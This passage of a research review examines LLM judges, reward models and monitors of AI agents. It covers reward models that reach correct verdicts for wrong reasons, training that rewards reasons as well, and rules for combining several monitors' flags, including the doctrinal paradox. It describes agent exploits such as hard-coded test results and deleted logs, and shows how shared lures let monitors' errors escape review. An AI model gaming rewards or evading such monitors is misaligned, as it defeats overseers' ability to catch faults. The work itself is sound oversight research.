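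Later work casts doubt on whether choosing judges from different providers makes them independent. In the Korean study, the average kappa with Korean rules was 0.697 for pairs of models from the same provider and 0.687 for pairs from different providers. With English rules, both figures were 0.745. These figures measure agreement on all verdicts, including correct ones, so they don't measure shared errors directly.

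Comparisons with people can reveal habits that models share and experts don't. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on counterspeech, replies that challenge hateful messages. The models compared pairs of replies to the same message on relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitableness (whether someone could use the reply without editing it). One model, OLMo 2 32B, had an average kappa of 0.390 with the other models and 0.107 with the experts. In 109 of 132 comparisons, it agreed more with the other model than with the experts. On suitableness, its kappa reached 0.746 with another model but never exceeded 0.042 with the experts.

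Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, in which GPT-5.4 wrote legal assessments of 22 European human rights cases about freedom of expression. Three law students and three LLM judges scored how comprehensive each step of the reasoning was, using the court's assessment as a reference. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that handles several raters, was 0.41 among the LLM judges and 0.09 among the students. The LLM judges' correlations with the students' average score ranged from 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges' scores were consistent with a pattern shared by the models, not with human judgment.

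That conclusion doesn't follow from the gap alone, because noisy human scores would also produce one. Suppose judges and experts all respond to the same underlying quality and otherwise err independently. Their correlations should then satisfy

judge–expert = √(judge–judge × expert–expert)

If alpha is treated as a correlation, the average of three students has an expected reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. The formula then predicts a correlation of √(0.41 × 0.23) = 0.31 between a judge and the students' average, which is within the observed range. The students' low agreement could therefore explain much of the gap. Their scores clustered near the top of the scale, which lowers alpha. 87% of the scores were within one point of each other. The students and the judges also ranked the three prompts for GPT-5.4 in the same order.

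The counterspeech result is harder to explain this way. If kappa is treated as a correlation, the experts' agreement with one another would have to be only 0.107² / 0.390 = 0.03. Unless it really was that close to chance, the models shared something that the experts did not. This may have been a tendency to pick a winner when shown both replies together, rather than a view about good counterspeech. The experts scored each reply separately, and Alali and colleagues counted equal scores as a tie, which made about half of the reference verdicts ties. When models also scored replies one at a time, OLMo agreed more with another model than with the experts in only 50 of 124 comparisons. However, many of the models gave every reply the same score, which makes kappa zero.

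Neither study compared the judges' written reasons. The counterspeech models returned only a score or a label, and the legal study compared scores. Both studies are therefore evidence about shared standards, which may or may not lead to shared reasons. Still, if models agree with each other much more than with competent experts, matching explanations from two models deserve less weight. This happens in the shared-lure case, where a fault was less likely when the reasons matched than when they differed.

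### Monitors of AI agents

None of these results shows whether two monitors that flag the same agent run name the same misconduct. Kezendirane's experiment partly answers this. In the main test described earlier, the Llama monitor caught 13 of 14 exploits and the Gemini monitor caught 9, so they must have flagged at least eight of the same episodes. But these counts don't show how often both monitors identified the exploit correctly.

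Llama flagged every episode with a padded delivery list but gave false explanations. Gemini usually described the padding correctly, but with one of its prompts it flagged none of these episodes. If a better prompt had led Gemini to flag them all for the right reason, the two monitors would have agreed on every verdict, though perhaps not on any of the reasons.

Figures from AI-text detection may not carry over to agent monitoring. A text detector checks for many signs of a single property, so two detectors can cite different sentences and still support the same conclusion. But an agent run can contain several separate offences. If one monitor reports a hard-coded test result and another reports a deleted log, someone who acts on only one report will leave the other problem in place.

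Measuring directly whether monitors agree on the reason for a verdict would require runs with known misconduct, including some with more than one offence. Each monitor would list every offence it found, cite the log entries that support it, and say which offence decided its verdict. A matcher that couldn't see the verdicts would then compare the reports with each other and with the known offences. The comparison with known offences would keep a shared false accusation from counting as agreement, and the comparison between reports would show whether two monitors tend to miss the same offences.

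## Reward models that prefer the right answer for the wrong reason

Training usually discards a reward model's reasons for its verdicts. If those verdicts rely on a shortcut, the shortcut can therefore shape the *policy* (the model being trained) without anyone noticing.

### Scoring a solution without the question

A scalar reward model outputs only a score, so researchers have to infer the reason for the score by changing the input. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. These models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, not which of two replies people would prefer. Deleting the problem and leaving only the solution generally changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution's steps or everything except the final answer.

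They also tested whether the missing problem affected best-of-N selection, a common use of such scores. A model writes N solutions to a problem, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of problems at the largest N tested, which was 16 for the Skywork reward models and 8 for the Llama ones.

| Reward model | No selection | Normal selection | Problem removed | Wrong problem attached |
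|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 8B, scores whole solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 8B, scores each step | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Removing the problem caused losses of between 0.2 and 3.0 percentage points. The Skywork losses look small partly because selection gained little there even with the problem included. Without the problem, the reward models kept between 71% and 93% of the gain from selection.

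The last column shows that the reward models do use the problem when there is one. With the wrong problem attached, the Llama models chose worse solutions than no selection would have given. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models check whether the input is internally consistent more than whether the solution answers the question. This isn't always a fault, because an arithmetic slip is visible without the problem and solutions usually repeat the problem's figures. It is dangerous when a coherent solution rests on a misreading of the problem, because the mistake is visible only by comparison with the problem. Attaching an entirely different problem doesn't test for this, since most misreadings are much subtler.

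### Equal accuracy, different policies

Generative reward models write reasons for their verdicts, so those reasons can be compared directly. *R-Align* compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, on three benchmarks of paired replies.

| Benchmark | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness: RRM-32B | Spurious correctness: Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
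| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

The paper illustrates spurious correctness with a user who froze while giving a presentation. Reply A sympathizes and offers a few suggestions in a bulleted list. Reply B explains that such anxiety involves the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The reference prefers A for its empathy, while the reward model prefers A for its bullet points. If the bullet points really produced that verdict, a policy trained on such verdicts would learn to write lists.

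The researchers then used each reward model to train a copy of Qwen3-8B, called the policy. For every prompt, the reward model compared the policy's reply with one that another model had written in advance. The policy received +1 if its reply won and −1 if it lost. A reply that was much longer than the prepared one automatically received −1, so the policy couldn't win just by writing more. Rewards rose steadily under both reward models. But on separate tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation, the scores of the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while those of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

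Equal accuracy can lead to such different results because the benchmarks contain a fixed set of replies, in which good formatting and good content may often go together. Training produces new replies and favours those the reward model scores highly, including well-formatted replies with poor content. The deletion classifier described earlier failed in the same way once deletions no longer coincided with faults.

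One pair of models can't establish this explanation, because RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B also differ in size and training. The researchers therefore compared policies trained with seven reward models. The policies' average scores correlated weakly with the reward models' accuracy (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark) but strongly with their fidelity (0.92 to 0.96). Fidelity is the share of items on which a reward model gave a correct verdict and a matching reason.

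Much of that contrast depends on RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores of the other six reward models give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity is still the better predictor on every benchmark, but on HelpSteer3 its lead shrinks from 0.58 to 0.08. Six models, all based on Qwen3, are too few to tell how large the real difference is.

A better test of verdicts might also have exposed RRM-32B. RM-Bench is designed to catch reward models that style can mislead. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* collects results on which RRM-32B scores 73.1% and RM-R1, another 32B model, scores 83.9%, even though RM-R1 was slightly less accurate than RRM-32B on all three benchmarks in *R-Align*. Nobody in these studies trained a policy with RM-R1, so it isn't certain that RM-Bench would have predicted the collapse. Still, researchers can look for a shortcut either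 by reading a model's reasons or by collecting items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, as HANS did for language inference.

### How verdict-only training changes the reasons

Developers usually train generative reward models by rewarding correct verdicts, regardless of the explanation. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that a model's Rationale Consistency, the average share of a human reviewer's points that the model recovers, fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on HelpSteer3 after this verdict-only training. On creative writing, which a different group of people had annotated, it fell from 0.239 to 0.168.

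The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 label the flaws in each reason. The share of reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% before training to 62.0% after verdict-only training. Reasons that concerned only style also became more common, as did claims that nobody could check against the replies. Remarks such as "Response B is more detailed" replaced evidence about where a reply went wrong.

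These changes happen because the reward depends only on the model's choice. A model that counts the characters in an advertisement and a model that relies on a heading that reads "under 100 characters" get the same reward if both pick the right advertisement. Counting takes more work and brings no extra reward, so training does nothing to preserve it.

Other studies partly confirm the decline. In *R-Align*, verdict-only training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. It also raised spurious correctness by about nine points on each of the other two benchmarks. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, spurious correctness fell by about one point on one benchmark and rose by one or two on the others, so the effect may depend on the model.

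*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) found a similar problem when revising a judge's rubric instead of training a reward model. One version of the revision procedure covered only items where the judge's label differed from the human one. Another also covered items where the labels agreed but the reasons didn't. On one of three criteria, the label-only version caused agreement on reasons to collapse in every round of revision.

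*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses the term "deceptive alignment" for a reward model that is right for the wrong reason. In AI safety, the term normally describes a model that has its own goals and behaves as its trainers want so that they won't change it. The paper cites work on that idea, but its own evidence involves no deliberate pretence. o3-mini, the paper's main example, relied on the heading instead of counting the characters. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other, because a model that was pretending could also write the reasons its trainers wanted to see.

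### Rewarding the verdict and the reason together

*R-Align* changes the reward so that a correct verdict is no longer enough:

1. Before training, Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference reason for each pair of replies.
2. The reward model in training writes an explanation and a verdict.
3. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is 0.
4. If the verdict is right, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks whether the explanation names the factors that decided the comparison in the reference. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

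*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* gives partial credit:

reward = average precision of the reasons × verdict

The verdict counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Average precision is higher when the list contains the human reviewer's points and ranks them near the top.

The effect on training depends on how a judgment compares with other judgments of the same item. The method used here, group relative policy optimization, samples several judgments and calculates an advantage for each:

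advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The table shows an invented group of four judgments.

| Judgment | Verdict-only reward | Advantage | Product reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, most points match | 1 | +0.58 | 0.75 | +1.63 |
| Right verdict, few points match | 1 | +0.58 | 0.25 | 0 |
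| Right verdict, no points match | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.82 |

The verdict-only reward encourages the unsupported judgment as much as the well-supported one, while the product discourages a right verdict with no matching reason exactly as much as a wrong verdict. The product also helps on easy items, because when all four verdicts are right it can still separate them by their reasons. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the verdict-only advantages are all 0 in this case, so the model learns nothing.

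*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that a model rewarded only for its reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted them. Such a reward depends only on the list of reasons, so a model that makes all of the reviewer's points and then picks the losing reply still gets full marks. Even without this kind of training, a model can give good reasons that don't support its verdict. In *PRIMEAPE*, Claude Sonnet 4 covered more of the annotators' reasons than any other judge, but an automatic check found that its explanations implied its own verdict only 70.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

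### What the combined rewards achieved

The combined reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* improved verdicts as well as reasons. The table gives results for two Qwen3 models, each trained once with the verdict-only reward and once with the combined (product) reward. JudgeBench is a benchmark that emphasizes difficult reasoning.

| Model and benchmark | Verdict-only reward | Product reward |
|---|---|---|
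| 14B, RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| 14B, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| 30B, RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| 30B, JudgeBench | 75.7% | 82.0% |

One-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons. Rationale Consistency rose to 0.372 on HelpSteer3, but only to 0.253 on creative writing, where the untrained model had scored 0.239. The training reasons came from HelpSteer3, so part of the larger gain on that dataset may come from learning what its reviewers tend to mention. On creative writing, the main benefit was preventing the decline that verdict-only training caused.

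The researchers then trained policies with the 30B reward models and tested them on Arena-Hard v2. Creative writing scores rose from 62.0% with the verdict-only reward model to 69.1% with the other. Hard prompt scores rose from 19.1% to 21.2%, but the confidence intervals overlap (17.5–20.9% and 19.6–23.4%), so that gain could be noise.

In *R-Align*, the reward reduced spurious correctness at both model sizes. The accuracy figures below are for HelpSteer3, and the policy scores are averages over eight benchmarks. The policy averaged 53.9 before training.

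| Reward model | Untrained | Verdict-only reward | Verdict-and-reason reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: accuracy | 72.9% | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| 8B: spurious correctness | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| 8B: policy's score | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| 14B: accuracy | 74.1% | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| 14B: spurious correctness | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| 14B: policy's score | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

A reward model trained to write approved reasons might learn to write them without changing how it decides. The reasons alone can't show whether this has happened, but the policy scores can help, because the policy learns only from the verdicts. If the policy's results improve, the verdicts must have changed. The 8B models provide the cleanest comparison because the two trained versions were almost equally accurate on all three benchmarks, yet their policies differed by 2.1 points.

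That difference is small and uneven. The policy trained with the 8B verdict-and-reason model did better than its verdict-only counterpart in mathematics and conversation, but worse on the instruction-following test IFBench (26.9 against 30.3, down from 32.0 before any training). The paper gives no error ranges for the policy scores. In an exception to the general pattern, verdict-only training at 14B made the reward model's reasons worse but its policy slightly better (59.4 against 59.1).

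### Checking that a reported error exists

Both of these rewards need a reference reason for every training item. A verifier of mathematical proofs doesn't need one, because another model can check a claim that a proof contains an error.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and then gives it a score. A complete proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Experts had scored the training proofs on the same scale. At first, the verifier's reward depended on how close its score came to theirs:

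score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If the experts scored a proof 0.5, a verifier that also scores it 0.5 gets full reward, even if the error it reports does not exist.

To close the gap, the researchers had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses. The mathematicians judged whether the reported problems existed and whether they justified the score. The researchers then trained a *meta-verifier* to give such grades itself, and multiplied its grade into the reward:

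reward = format × score reward × meta-verifier's grade

The format term is 1 if the output contains the required parts. A right score with an invented error now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

This check can work even when a reference misses a real fault. If the verifier reports a fatal gap that no reference mentions, the meta-verifier can confirm that the gap is real and serious enough to justify a score of 0.

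The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores became no more accurate, unlike in the reward-model studies, where better reasons did improve verdicts. The rise in quality is also less certain than the figures suggest, because they come from the same meta-verifier that the verifier was trained to satisfy. Grades from mathematicians would have been stronger evidence. Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a proof-writing model, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This result reflects the whole system and doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

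Later work suggests that wrong reasons are still common among proof verifiers. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 888 proofs of university-level problems. Experts had analysed each proof in full, separating fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. The paper scored the models once on their verdicts alone and once on whether the reason and the location of the error also matched the experts' analysis. The stricter scoring lowered the average F1, which balances accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, by 9.0 points.

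Nearly all of the loss came from invalid proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but gave an acceptable reason for only 55.1% of them, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete reason. Across the 11 models, that share ranged from 8% to 27%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share, but it rejected only 37.9% of the invalid proofs.

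Requiring a matching reason made almost no difference on valid proofs. A valid proof has no fatal error to name, so a verifier that accepts it has little to get wrong in its reason. The test therefore can't distinguish a verifier that checked every step from one that accepts by default. Several of the models probably lean towards accepting. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, accepted 94.0% of the valid proofs but also 51.0% of the invalid ones.

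Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier both ways. Rewarding only the verdict raised its F1 from 61.5 to 66.4, and rewarding the reason as well raised it to 69.0, even though this F1 counted only verdicts. The verifier rewarded for both rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the one rewarded only for verdicts. These results are in the same direction as those of the reward-model studies, but the test set had only 94 proofs, so the difference in rejections is fewer than five proofs.

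### Problems with reference reasons

Preferences rarely depend on a single error that someone can confirm, so most methods for training reward models still rely on references. The weakest part of *R-Align* is the quality of its references. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote them and judged the matches, so its low spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 (5.6%) is weak evidence that it judges well.

Models look worse when judged against human reviewers' reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also used HelpSteer3, but kept the reviewers' points as the standard. None of the 19 models it tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, recovered much more than 40% of those points. The two measures differ, since one checks whether an explanation names the deciding factor and the other counts every point. Still, the papers draw opposite conclusions about whether a language model can replace human reviewers. *R-Align* relies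 on model-written references for most of its training data, while *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* concludes that current models are not yet reliable substitutes for people.

For HelpSteer3, Gemini wrote the references by combining the comments of three human reviewers, but elsewhere it mostly had to justify a reply already labeled the winner. If the label is wrong, or was an arbitrary choice between two equally good replies, Gemini still produces a confident reason, and the reward model learns to give it. The gap between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B doesn't depend on such references, however, because it is just as clear on HelpSteer3 as on the other benchmarks.

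Evidence from mathematics suggests that knowing the correct answer both helps and harms a model that checks solutions. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check solutions step by step and trained reward models on the results. When the checker knew the correct final answer, it tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that reached that answer and to reject sound steps in solutions that didn't. The reward model trained on these checks reached an F1 of 66.4 at finding errors. Without the answer, training on a majority vote over 16 checks of each step gave 67.5, but training on a single check gave only 63.9. Knowing the answer therefore helped unless the researchers ran many more checks.

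Chen and colleagues designed their references to avoid this bias. Their teacher model never sees which reply won:

1. The teacher lists the differences between the two replies, quotes the evidence and marks each difference as material or immaterial. Length and formatting normally count as immaterial.
2. It writes evaluation criteria from the list of differences, without access to the replies themselves.
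3. It judges both replies on each criterion, then picks a winner.
4. The researchers discard the result if the winner is wrong or if a quotation doesn't appear in the replies.

The second step prevents the teacher from choosing a favourite and then inventing criteria to suit it, though the teacher could still slant the list of differences. The last step also lets some bad reasons through, because a teacher that guesses between two replies is right half the time, and a correct guess with plausible criteria and accurate quotations will pass.

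The training reward is again the verdict multiplied by the share of reference points that the model recovers. To limit padding, if the reference has four points and the model makes twelve, only the first four count. An 8B model trained this way averaged 81.1% on RM-Bench and the first version of RewardBench, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o, a much older model. The main comparison leaves out the models from *R-Align*, so it can't show whether hiding the label produced better references.

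Hiding the label also doesn't stop a reference from leaving out a valid reason. *R-Align* replies that strong models rarely fail its test and so seem to converge on the same logic, but this isn't true of all strong models. On HelpSteer3, the non-reasoning version of GPT-5 failed on 20.5% of its correct verdicts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on 24.9%, or 29.5% when it reasoned first. In some of these failures, the model may have given a sound reason that Gemini's reference left out.

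Such errors would affect comparisons between models less than the absolute figures. If 20% of every model's correct verdicts had a valid reason that the matcher rejected, the true spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 would be 39.0% for RRM-32B and 20.0% for Qwen3-14B, and the gap would still be 19 points. The errors do more direct harm in training, because the reward model gets no reward for a valid reason that the reference lacks and learns to prefer whatever the reference writer tends to mention.

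### Judging a reason without a reference

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, argue that agreement with a reference is the wrong test in both directions. A sound reason may differ from the reference, and a reason that resembles it may still contain false claims. Their method, DeCert, scores an explanation on three properties:

- *Soundness* is whether the evidence supports each claim and whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it. A conclusion can't score higher than its weakest premise.
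- *Coverage* is how many of the important issues the explanation addresses. A separate model lists up to six issues after reading the replies, but without seeing the explanation or its verdict.
- *Decision support* is whether the confirmed claims are enough to justify the verdict.

Decision support quantifies the earlier point that one error in reply A doesn't make reply B better. Each criterion has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For general questions, correctness and instruction following count for 0.30 each, completeness for 0.25 and clarity for 0.15. A criterion's weight counts for A if the explanation establishes that A is better on it. If the explanation doesn't cover a criterion, the method uses the worst case and counts the weight against A.

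Suppose an explanation for preferring A establishes only that A is more correct. The balance is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, so the other criteria could still overturn the verdict. If it also establishes that A follows the instructions better, the balance is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20, and A wins regardless of how the responses compare on completeness and clarity. The method converts the balance b into a score of (1 + b)/2, which gives 0.30 for the first explanation and 0.60 for the second.

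The quality of an explanation, Q, is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so a zero on any of them makes Q zero. The method then ranks several judgments of the same item:

total = (verdict + λQ) / (1 + λ)

The verdict again scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the explanation counts. If λ is 0.5, a right verdict with the worst explanation gets 0.67 and a wrong verdict with the best explanation gets 0.33. A right verdict therefore always ranks above a wrong one, whereas the product reward gives an unsupported right verdict the same score as a wrong one. The model learns from pairs of high-ranked and low-ranked judgments, including pairs in which both verdicts were right and only the explanations differed.

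With Qwen3-8B, DeCert scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5% for verdict-only training on the same source data. On JudgeBench, where a judgment counted only if it was right with the replies in both orders, DeCert scored 52.0% and verdict-only training scored 48.3%. The DeCert model's reasons also came closer to the human reviewers' points on HelpSteer3, although its training used no human reasons.

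Sun and colleagues also edited one reply in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the assessment of that issue in the explanation changed too. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of explanations in which it changed rose from 64.5% to 88.9% after training. This result makes it less likely that the model writes stock explanations, but the researchers note that it doesn't show what produced the verdict.

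DeCert still relies partly on a reference, since its list of important issues serves as one and an explanation loses marks for leaving out anything on it. The model that writes the list isn't told which reply won, which is an advantage over references written from a known winner. But if the list omits an issue, an explanation that raises it gets no credit for it under coverage.

The same study provides an outside test of *R-Align*, whose 8B reward model averaged 60.7% on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The study's own verdict-only model, also built on Qwen3-8B, averaged 60.9%. The reward for matching reasons therefore gave no visible advantage in verdicts, though differences in the models' training data and methods could hide one. These scores are comparable only within a study, since GRAM-R², another reward model, scores 69.8% on RM-Bench in this one and 85.7% in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*.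 Sun and colleagues did not test the main claim of *R-Align*, which concerns the policies trained with reward models rather than the reward models themselves.

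## Using reasons to combine overseers and direct human review

Reasons are also useful after training, when several overseers have judged the same item and someone has to act on the result. A developer can use these reasons to choose which items a person should check, or combine them into a joint verdict.

### Sending different reasons to a person

One simple review rule is to send an item to a human reviewer when two overseers flag it for different reasons, and to let the flag stand when their reasons match. The table applies this rule to 1,000 code changes, 100 of them bad, using the probabilities from the three constructed cases and assuming that the reviewer is always right.

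| | One defect | Five defects | Shared lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that both monitors flag | 73 | 73 | 109 |
| False flags among them | 9 | 9 | 45 |
| Changes sent to a person | 20 | 62 | 17 |
| False flags caught | 8 | 8 | 4–5 |
| False flags caught by reviewing as many at random | 2–3 | 7–8 | 7 |

When each bad change has one defect and the monitors' errors are independent, the rule works very well. The person reviews 20 changes and catches 8 of the 9 false flags. With five defects per bad change, the person still catches 8 but has to review nearly everything, because two monitors often name different real defects.

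With a shared lure, the rule catches fewer false flags than human review of a random sample of the same size would. About 40 of the 45 false flags skip human review because both monitors named the same harmless feature. The developer might not notice, since the review queue is slightly shorter than in the one-defect case.

Each monitor's accuracy is the same in all three cases, so it can't show which case applies. Before adopting the rule, a developer has to measure how many double flags are false and how often the reasons differ, separately for good and bad items. This requires people to review some flags with matching reasons too. In a sample of 50 such flags, about one would be false if errors were independent, and about 22 if the monitors shared the lure. It makes sense to keep sampling afterward, because a new model or a new kind of task can introduce a new lure.

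The developer also needs to know the matcher's error rate. If the matcher wrongly accepts a fifth of the pairs that differ, the rule catches six or seven false flags in the one-defect case instead of eight. The rule also does not reduce missed faults. Of the 100 bad changes, 32 get a flag from only one monitor and four get none.

### Agreement between formal readings

*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) tested a stricter version of this rule. The Formal Context Protocol (FCP) checks AI-written work against the request that produced it. Two language models separately translate each requirement into a precise property, and a prover decides whether the work satisfies that property. The verdict is that the requirement holds, and the formal translation is the reason. If the two translations differ, FCP looks for a case that one accepts and the other rejects, and a person decides which translation is right.

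In a study of four hardware designs, Shashank compared several rules for accepting a requirement without human review. The table shows how many readings each rule accepted on the reference designs and how many violated requirements it accepted on faulty ones.

| Condition for acceptance | Accepted on reference designs | Violations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One formalizer's reading proved | 92 of 104 | 56 of 244 |
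| Both readings proved, without comparing them | 77 of 104 | 10 of 244 |
| Readings equivalent, given the other requirements | 31 of 104 | 0 of 244 |
| Readings equivalent in every situation | 7 of 104 | 0 of 244 |

The second row requires agreement on the verdict, and the last two rows also require agreement on the reason. Comparing the readings eliminated the remaining ten errors, but a person had to review at least 73 of the 104 readings instead of 27.

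The two formalizers disagreed on 45 requirements, and each disagreement involved a real error. This is expected, because two readings that aren't equivalent can't both match the intended one. The result therefore applies to monitors whose reasons contradict each other, but not to monitors that name different, compatible faults. When the formalizers agreed, they were right nine times and wrong twice. Both mistakes came from an ambiguous sentence that the formalizers had read the same way.

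Every form of agreement in the wider study failed at least once. In ten coding tasks, all 30 programs passed tests written by the same model but still violated the request. In eight tasks, programs by three models gave identical wrong answers on every input tested. Pairs of formalizers agreed on a wrong reading in three tasks. Shashank had planted a contradiction in each coding request, which made failures much more likely than on ordinary requests. All the models were versions of Claude.

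FCP failed to catch one of these shared readings. A request specified that a gift card must reject any load that would take it over $500, and that loads of $100 or more earn a $5 bonus. It did not specify whether the bonus counted towards the limit. Both formalizers and all three programs counted it, so FCP approved three violations of the literal rule.

Shashank's remedy was to add a formalizer told to adopt the interpretation nobody had chosen, and to send any requirement that this changed to the request's author. Over the ten tasks, this removed all three false approvals but also held back 12 of the 87 correct ones. A similar step might expose a lure shared by two monitors. A third monitor could be told to argue that the supposed fault is harmless, and a person could review the flags for which it makes a good case.

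### Voting on verdicts and voting on reasons

A developer with three or more overseers can also have them vote, but the result may depend on what they vote on. Suppose a third monitor, Monitor C, flags the invoice change for exposing a password, and each monitor then votes on all three alleged faults.

| | Hard-coded total? | Deleted log? | Exposed password? | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
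| Monitor B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monitor C | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

All three monitors vote to flag the change, but each names a different fault, so each reason loses 1 to 2. If the monitors vote on the reasons and a program derives the verdict, the change passes, even though it contains a hard-coded total and deletes the log. This count is valid only if each monitor looked for all three faults. A monitor that mentions only the log may never have checked the total, so its silence about the total shouldn't count as a "no".

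Legal scholars call this problem the doctrinal paradox. In *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993), it arises when an appeal court has to decide several issues in one case. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) repeats Kornhauser and Sager's example of a defendant who is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
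|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant wins if the court votes directly on liability, but loses if it votes on each of the two issues and derives the result from those votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* calls the first procedure conclusion-based and the second premise-based.

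List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider a group of at least two people who judge two basic statements, the statement that both are true, and its denial. The theorem places three conditions on the procedure that combines their judgments:

- *Universal domain*: it accepts every combination of judgments that are rational for each individual.
- *Anonymity*: it gives the same result if people exchange their sets of judgments.
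- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on which individuals accept that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Judgments are complete if the group accepts each statement or its denial, consistent if it never accepts both, and deductively closed if it accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts.

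The contract case proves this for three judges. Two judges accept that the contract was valid, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that these two claims are not both true. Since each of the three statements has two supporters, anonymity and systematicity require the court to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the court rejects all three, it rejects the statement that the two claims are not both true, so by completeness it must accept that both are true. This implies that the contract was valid, which the court has rejected.

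A group therefore has to give something up, and List and Pettit discuss several options. One is to limit which combinations of judgments occur. If an odd number of monitors differ only in strictness, so that each reports every fault a more lenient one does, majority votes on the faults and the verdict are always consistent. But such monitors add little to one another. A developer who chooses monitors for their different blind spots is more likely to run into the paradox.

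The group can also give up anonymity by letting one person decide, perhaps only when the votes conflict. The review rule does something similar when it sends cases with differing reasons to a person. Or the group can give up systematicity by voting only on the reasons and deriving the verdict from them.

An invented example shows how the choice of rule affects accuracy. Suppose a change can have three possible faults. Each monitor detects a real fault 60% of the time and reports an absent one 5% of the time, and all errors are independent. The table compares two rules. The first flags a change when at least two of three monitors report any fault, even if the faults differ. The second flags it only when at least two report the same fault.

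| Change | Flagged by vote on verdict | Flagged by vote on each fault |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| One fault | 70.3% | 65.3% |
| Three faults | 98.8% | 95.6% |

Voting on each fault cuts false flags by more than half but misses more bad changes. The better method depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how many changes are bad.

Kornhauser and Sager likewise argue that neither procedure is always better. They recommend that judges discuss the conflict and then hold a "metavote" on which procedure to use, considering factors such as whether the outcome or its rationale matters more, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences are. Mongin (2018) notes in *Judgment Aggregation* that legal scholars have found no clear-cut solution.

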